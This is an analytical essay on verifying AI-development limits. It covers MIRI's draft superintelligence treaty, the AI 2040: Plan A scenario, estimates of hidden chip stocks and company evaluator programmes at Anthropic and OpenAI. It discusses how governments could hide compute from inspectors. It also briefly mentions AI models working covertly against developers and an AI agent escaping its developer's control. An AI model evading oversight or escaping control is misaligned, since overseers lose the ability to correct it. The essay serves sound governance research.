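Nothing companies or governments had agreed to by early December 2026 would be likely to uncover a hidden AI project. Two companies now let outside assessors examine unreleased models, but largely on terms the companies set. Researchers have drafted much stronger agreements, two of which deal with cheating in detail. MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would halt progress towards superintelligence. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from July 2026, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Both assume that some chips would stay hidden, but they differ on how dangerous those chips would be.

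### The limits in MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition of countries, led by the United States and China, that would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model. The draft measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in a training run.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
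|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training below these limits | Above 10²² FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training | Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | Above 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only in declared and monitored facilities |

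MIRI's researchers describe these numbers as guesses. The ban would have covered many models that already existed in 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A cluster of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 that year, needs roughly a week to perform 10²² FLOP, so it would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

Each country would have 120 days to move its larger clusters into declared facilities and register every chip in them. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. People could still run existing models.

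Limits on computation would weaken as algorithms improved. The draft assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²² three years later. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose models more capable or more efficient, or make cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would check the code for every training run above 10²² FLOP against a list of approved methods. An unfamiliar technique would suggest that someone had been doing banned research.

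An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement and approve *challenge inspections* of suspicious sites. The draft requires consensus for the council's "proactive" decisions, and if that rule covers these inspections, either country could block an inspection of itself. But a veto would look suspicious, and each country would still have its own satellites and spies. The coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions against a country that broke the rules, and could go as far as destroying its AI infrastructure.

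### MIRI's answer to the objection that China would cheat

Critics of the draft object that China would sign it and then start a secret project. MIRI replied in a follow-up post. Its author expects inspectors to find the vast majority of existing chips and effectively all new ones. He guesses that they would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, but stresses that nobody knows. A government could hide chips before the agreement began, or buy gaming processors and modify them. The hidden stock should shrink as chips wear out and inspectors find more.

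Even the low end of that guess would be a serious breach. At the speed the draft assumes, 10,000 H100s working together would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in just over a day, and 500,000 would pass it in about half an hour. In six months the smaller stock could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 40 times what DeepSeek-R1 took. Running it would need about 10 megawatts, near the smallest size that satellites can reliably recognise. The larger stock would need around 700 megawatts, so hiding it would require splitting it among many sites or leaving most of it switched off.

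The research ban is harder to verify. According to the post, MIRI has neither a precise definition of the banned research nor a settled way to check for it. Controlling chips would not stop much of the research, since many innovations need few chips.

MIRI is optimistic partly because frontier AI progress depends on a small number of people. The post's guess is that algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its present rate if the 500 best researchers stopped working on frontier AI. Governments could interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and place permanent auditors in companies that used to do AI research. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power plant.

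This approach would work less well once AI does much of the research. The post's author wrote that, as far as he knew, AI was not yet good enough to drive progress. According to a summary by thezvi, METR had concluded by November 2026 that AI systems doing AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration it found at Anthropic. The draft focuses on training, so a government could secretly run a capable model that already existed when the agreement began. According to the draft, if such a model could largely automate AI research, inspectors would also have to control how people use it, which would be more intrusive. Negotiators would therefore need to know about each side's internal models before signing.

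MIRI's answer also relies on fear. The post argues that leaders who believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would spend billions on verification and threaten to destroy any AI infrastructure they could not inspect. This "verification at gunpoint", as the post calls it, would strongly deter governments that shared the belief. But a government that privately expected to control its superintelligence would have much more to gain from cheating, and its rivals could not bomb a data centre they had not found.

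A long halt would also leave governments unsure how far a hidden project might have got. A MIRI post discusses a *shadow project*, in which an international authority would find out what could be done with as many chips as a cheat might have. The drawback is that the authority might build the system the treaty was meant to prevent, and the post takes no firm position on the idea.

### How Plan A limits a hidden project

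*AI 2040: Plan A* comes from the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even a slow takeoff could let one project dominate. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, by ten years. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the aim as about a decade of slower and more transparent development to give researchers time to make AI safe.

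AI keeps improving in this scenario, mostly through chips added under supervision, while the two governments hold back progress in algorithms. The AI Futures Project chose this approach largely because hidden projects can copy algorithms but not data centres.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would tell chip factories to supply only licensed customers and send auditors and inspectors to check that they complied. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide easily, and investigators would find many others through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Epoch AI has traced only 78% of leading AI chips to their owners, and far fewer to particular buildings. Governments could demand records that Epoch AI has never seen, but none has yet attempted a search on this scale.

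The AI Futures Project has also modelled a Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the deal. It estimates an 80% chance that, if both countries acted competently, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Its median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later. Team members had different intuitions about these numbers, and the group says it remains substantially uncertain.

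In one branch of the scenario, a hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research. The earlier formula for catching up with less compute gives a rough estimate of how long a hidden project would need to match the best declared model from the start of the deal. The table compares each hidden stock with the 100 million H100-equivalents used for research. As before, *e* is the factor by which better methods cut a model's compute needs each year.

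| Hidden stock (H100-equivalents) | Share of research compute | *e* = 1.5 | *e* = 3 | *e* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.5% | 13.1 years | 4.8 years | 3.0 years |
| 1.5 million | 1.5% | 10.4 years | 3.8 years | 2.3 years |
| 2.8 million | 2.8% | 8.8 years | 3.3 years | 2.0 years |

These waiting times are not in the plan. They assume that the hidden project gets every improvement immediately, makes none of its own, and keeps the same number of chips. They suggest that slowing algorithmic progress would delay a cheat more than finding more of its chips would. Cutting the hidden stock from 1.5 million chips to 500,000 adds about a year to the wait at *e* = 3, while reducing *e* from 3 to 1.5 adds more than six years.

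### Whether the number of hidden chips or their share matters

MIRI's researchers argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, regardless of their share of the world's total. Plan A relies much more on that share being small. Its declared projects keep advancing, so a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage over countries with many millions, though it might overtake everyone else if they had stopped.

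Which number matters more depends on what a government fears. A small hidden project is unlikely to dominate the world while its rivals have far more powerful AI. But it could build a system that it can't control, and its rivals' larger data centres might not help then. Plan A should therefore reassure a government more if it mainly fears domination than if it mainly fears loss of control.

The large declared stock of chips could also deter cheating. If the United States or China caught the other running a secret project, it could switch its own supervised data centres to full-speed research. A cheat with 1% of the world's compute would probably lose the resulting race. The researcher Tom Davidson sees the same stock as a danger and calls it "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed for any reason, including a false alarm, the race would resume with far more chips than before. Limiting compute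 while letting algorithms improve would avoid this, but would help hidden projects catch up.

### Whether a pause wastes the leader's lead

Opponents of a pause say it would give up the American lead. MIRI's researchers list this loss among the drawbacks of their treaty. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

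A critic of Plan A raised the related objection that a hidden project could keep working during the slowdown, using up the United States' whole lead by the end. The plan's defenders replied that a project with so little compute would advance slowly, and that in the scenario the United States is very confident by 2040 that no hidden project exists. The reply depends on verification working as well in practice as it does in the scenario.

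A joint limit on capability would affect the lead over declared rivals differently from the lead over hidden ones. Chinese companies would draw level with American ones, erasing a lead of perhaps four to eight months on current measurements, or more for an American company whose internal models put it further ahead. Companies that complied would keep their lead over a hidden project only while its shortage of chips outweighed whatever it learned from everyone else. Starting the agreement early would help protect that lead. Kokotajlo's group considers hidden projects much more worrying if a deal begins when AI is already doing most AI research.

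### Whether either government would cheat

In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that Plan A does too little about research. If someone discovered a much more efficient learning algorithm, superintelligence might run on modest hardware, and chip tracking would then achieve little. The critic wanted governments to restrict the publication of such work, and wanted the United States and China to station officials permanently in each other's laboratories.

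Another commenter pointed out that both governments would learn of the new algorithm and could each run it secretly on a small number of chips. The agreement would survive only if each government was too afraid of losing control to run the system, even knowing that the other could be running it. The critic agreed that this would still be very bad, but thought restrictions on research would at least delay such a discovery.

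The reply on behalf of Plan A was that it does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that banning researchers from discussing ideas would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Secrecy in one country could also prompt others to spend more on AI. But hidden projects can use any method that Plan A makes public. Both plans become much less reliable if superintelligence needs few chips. MIRI's treaty at least bans the research that might make this possible, though MIRI has not yet worked out how to enforce the ban.

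### What American companies have promised

The promises companies have made so far are much weaker than either plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He called for *embedded evaluators* (outside experts who work inside AI companies), industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that his company would do the same.

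Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They promised internal safety controls and independent auditors, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The table compares these promises with the dialogue the United States and China agreed to hold.

| Arrangement | Who has made a promise | What outsiders check | Could it reveal an internal model? | Could it reveal an undeclared project? |
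|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's call for a slower pace | Nobody, beyond the pledges on evaluators | Nothing about pace | No | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Models, training and safeguards, within agreed limits | Yes, if the company gives access | No, except perhaps one inside the company |
| White House Accord | Six American companies | Safety controls | Possibly, to the auditor | No |
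| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Nothing | Only if a government volunteers it | Only if a government volunteers it |

An auditor would probably need a list of a company's models to judge its safety controls, so the accord could reveal internal models to an outsider. But the companies have not promised to publish such a list, and an auditor who visits declared offices and data centres is unlikely to find what a company has concealed. Auditors also can't inspect companies that haven't signed. The six signatories do not include any Chinese developer or Microsoft, which recently reported a base model close to one of OpenAI's on one measure.

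### What evaluators can see at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees will have access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic's staff may tell them almost anything except user data, legal information and details of how the models are built. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its conclusions, but it can ask for redactions in categories agreed beforehand.

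METR's November study of Anthropic shows what this kind of access can reveal, although the company treats that study as separate from the embedded evaluators, ETV Bharat reported. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the study's findings depended on the redacted evidence, so readers knew that something was missing but not what it was. METR added that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain about it.

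Rivals would learn less from such reports than the public might expect. Anthropic names compute and training information as examples of what it can't share publicly, and a rival would need this information to estimate Anthropic's lead. An evaluator can report that a model is dangerous without saying how many months ahead it is. Withholding this information protects the company's secrets but does little to reassure a competitor that fears falling behind.

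Anthropic has also chosen evaluators with different degrees of independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture for its evaluations, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator that depends on a company for income may be reluctant to report that the company is hiding something.

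### What evaluators can see at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a particular task:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models work covertly against their developers.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) and test the systems that monitor its models.
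- Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception.

This access could reveal internal models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will be able to examine some unreleased models, along with training data and records of flagged behaviour. But OpenAI and the assessors agree beforehand what each assessor will see. An assessor studying one training run may have no reason to learn of another, and none of the four is responsible for listing every model the company has trained.

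Tips from employees could fill some of these gaps, but the programme makes them hard to give. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, so anyone warning it about a concealed model would have to do so with OpenAI's knowledge. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that the industry has no standards for this work yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

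Mowshowitz (2026), in the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He quotes Apollo Research's terms, which bar it from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo Research may report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work essential. Even a report that described only what the assessors were unable to check could show outsiders where to ask further questions.

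The assessments are also short compared with the time a company can keep a model internal. Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of six weeks. If OpenAI finished a model just after an assessor left, it could remain unknown until another assessment. Even a model that Apollo Research saw on its first day might not appear in a public report for four months or more. In a fast takeoff, permanent access and immediate warnings would be much more useful than a detailed report at the end of an assessment.

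### Why a company agreement is easier to undercut

A promise among companies to slow down can fail even if every signatory keeps it and embedded evaluators could prove it, because a developer outside the agreement can catch up. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of a Chinese developer and agree to halve their speed. If the Chinese developer doesn't slow down, it gains half a month's worth of progress on them every month and catches up after a year. If the American companies stop altogether, it catches up in six months.

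An agreement among states could cover companies that never volunteered, because governments can pass laws, inspect data centres and punish violations at home. It would still leave out non-member countries, criminals and any private group that evaded its own government. One commenter on a MIRI post asked how a treaty would stop a drug cartel from buying unwanted chips and hiring researchers. The post's author replied that the treaty would leave a legal market for chips, so fewer would be unwanted, and that few people have the necessary skills. He accepted that the problem was not trivial.

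A government could also cheat in ways that a company can't, by running a secret military project and ordering its intelligence agencies and domestic inspectors to protect it. A treaty therefore needs checks by the other side as well as by national regulators. So far, neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to any.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to start talks on AI. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised a meeting by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are otherwise similar and say the two countries will discuss risks and benefits and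 set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the talks should also help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He did not mention inspections, chip registers or limits on training.

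The incident channel could still make a false alarm less dangerous. If American analysts suspected that a site near Beijing was a secret data centre, officials could ask about it before anyone considered sabotage. But the Chinese government could lie, and American officials would have little reason to believe a denial they couldn't check. The channel is better suited to accidents that both sides want to contain, such as an AI agent that escapes its developer's control and attacks computers in the other country.

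Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. The same day, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). By early December, neither government appeared to have published an account of any session of the dialogue itself. The two presidents were due to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

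Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected the new curbs to test US-China relations. The restrictions may slow Chinese developers by reducing the compute they can rent. They could also make those developers harder to monitor, because a company that switches from renting chips abroad to using domestic ones no longer leaves records with a foreign supplier.
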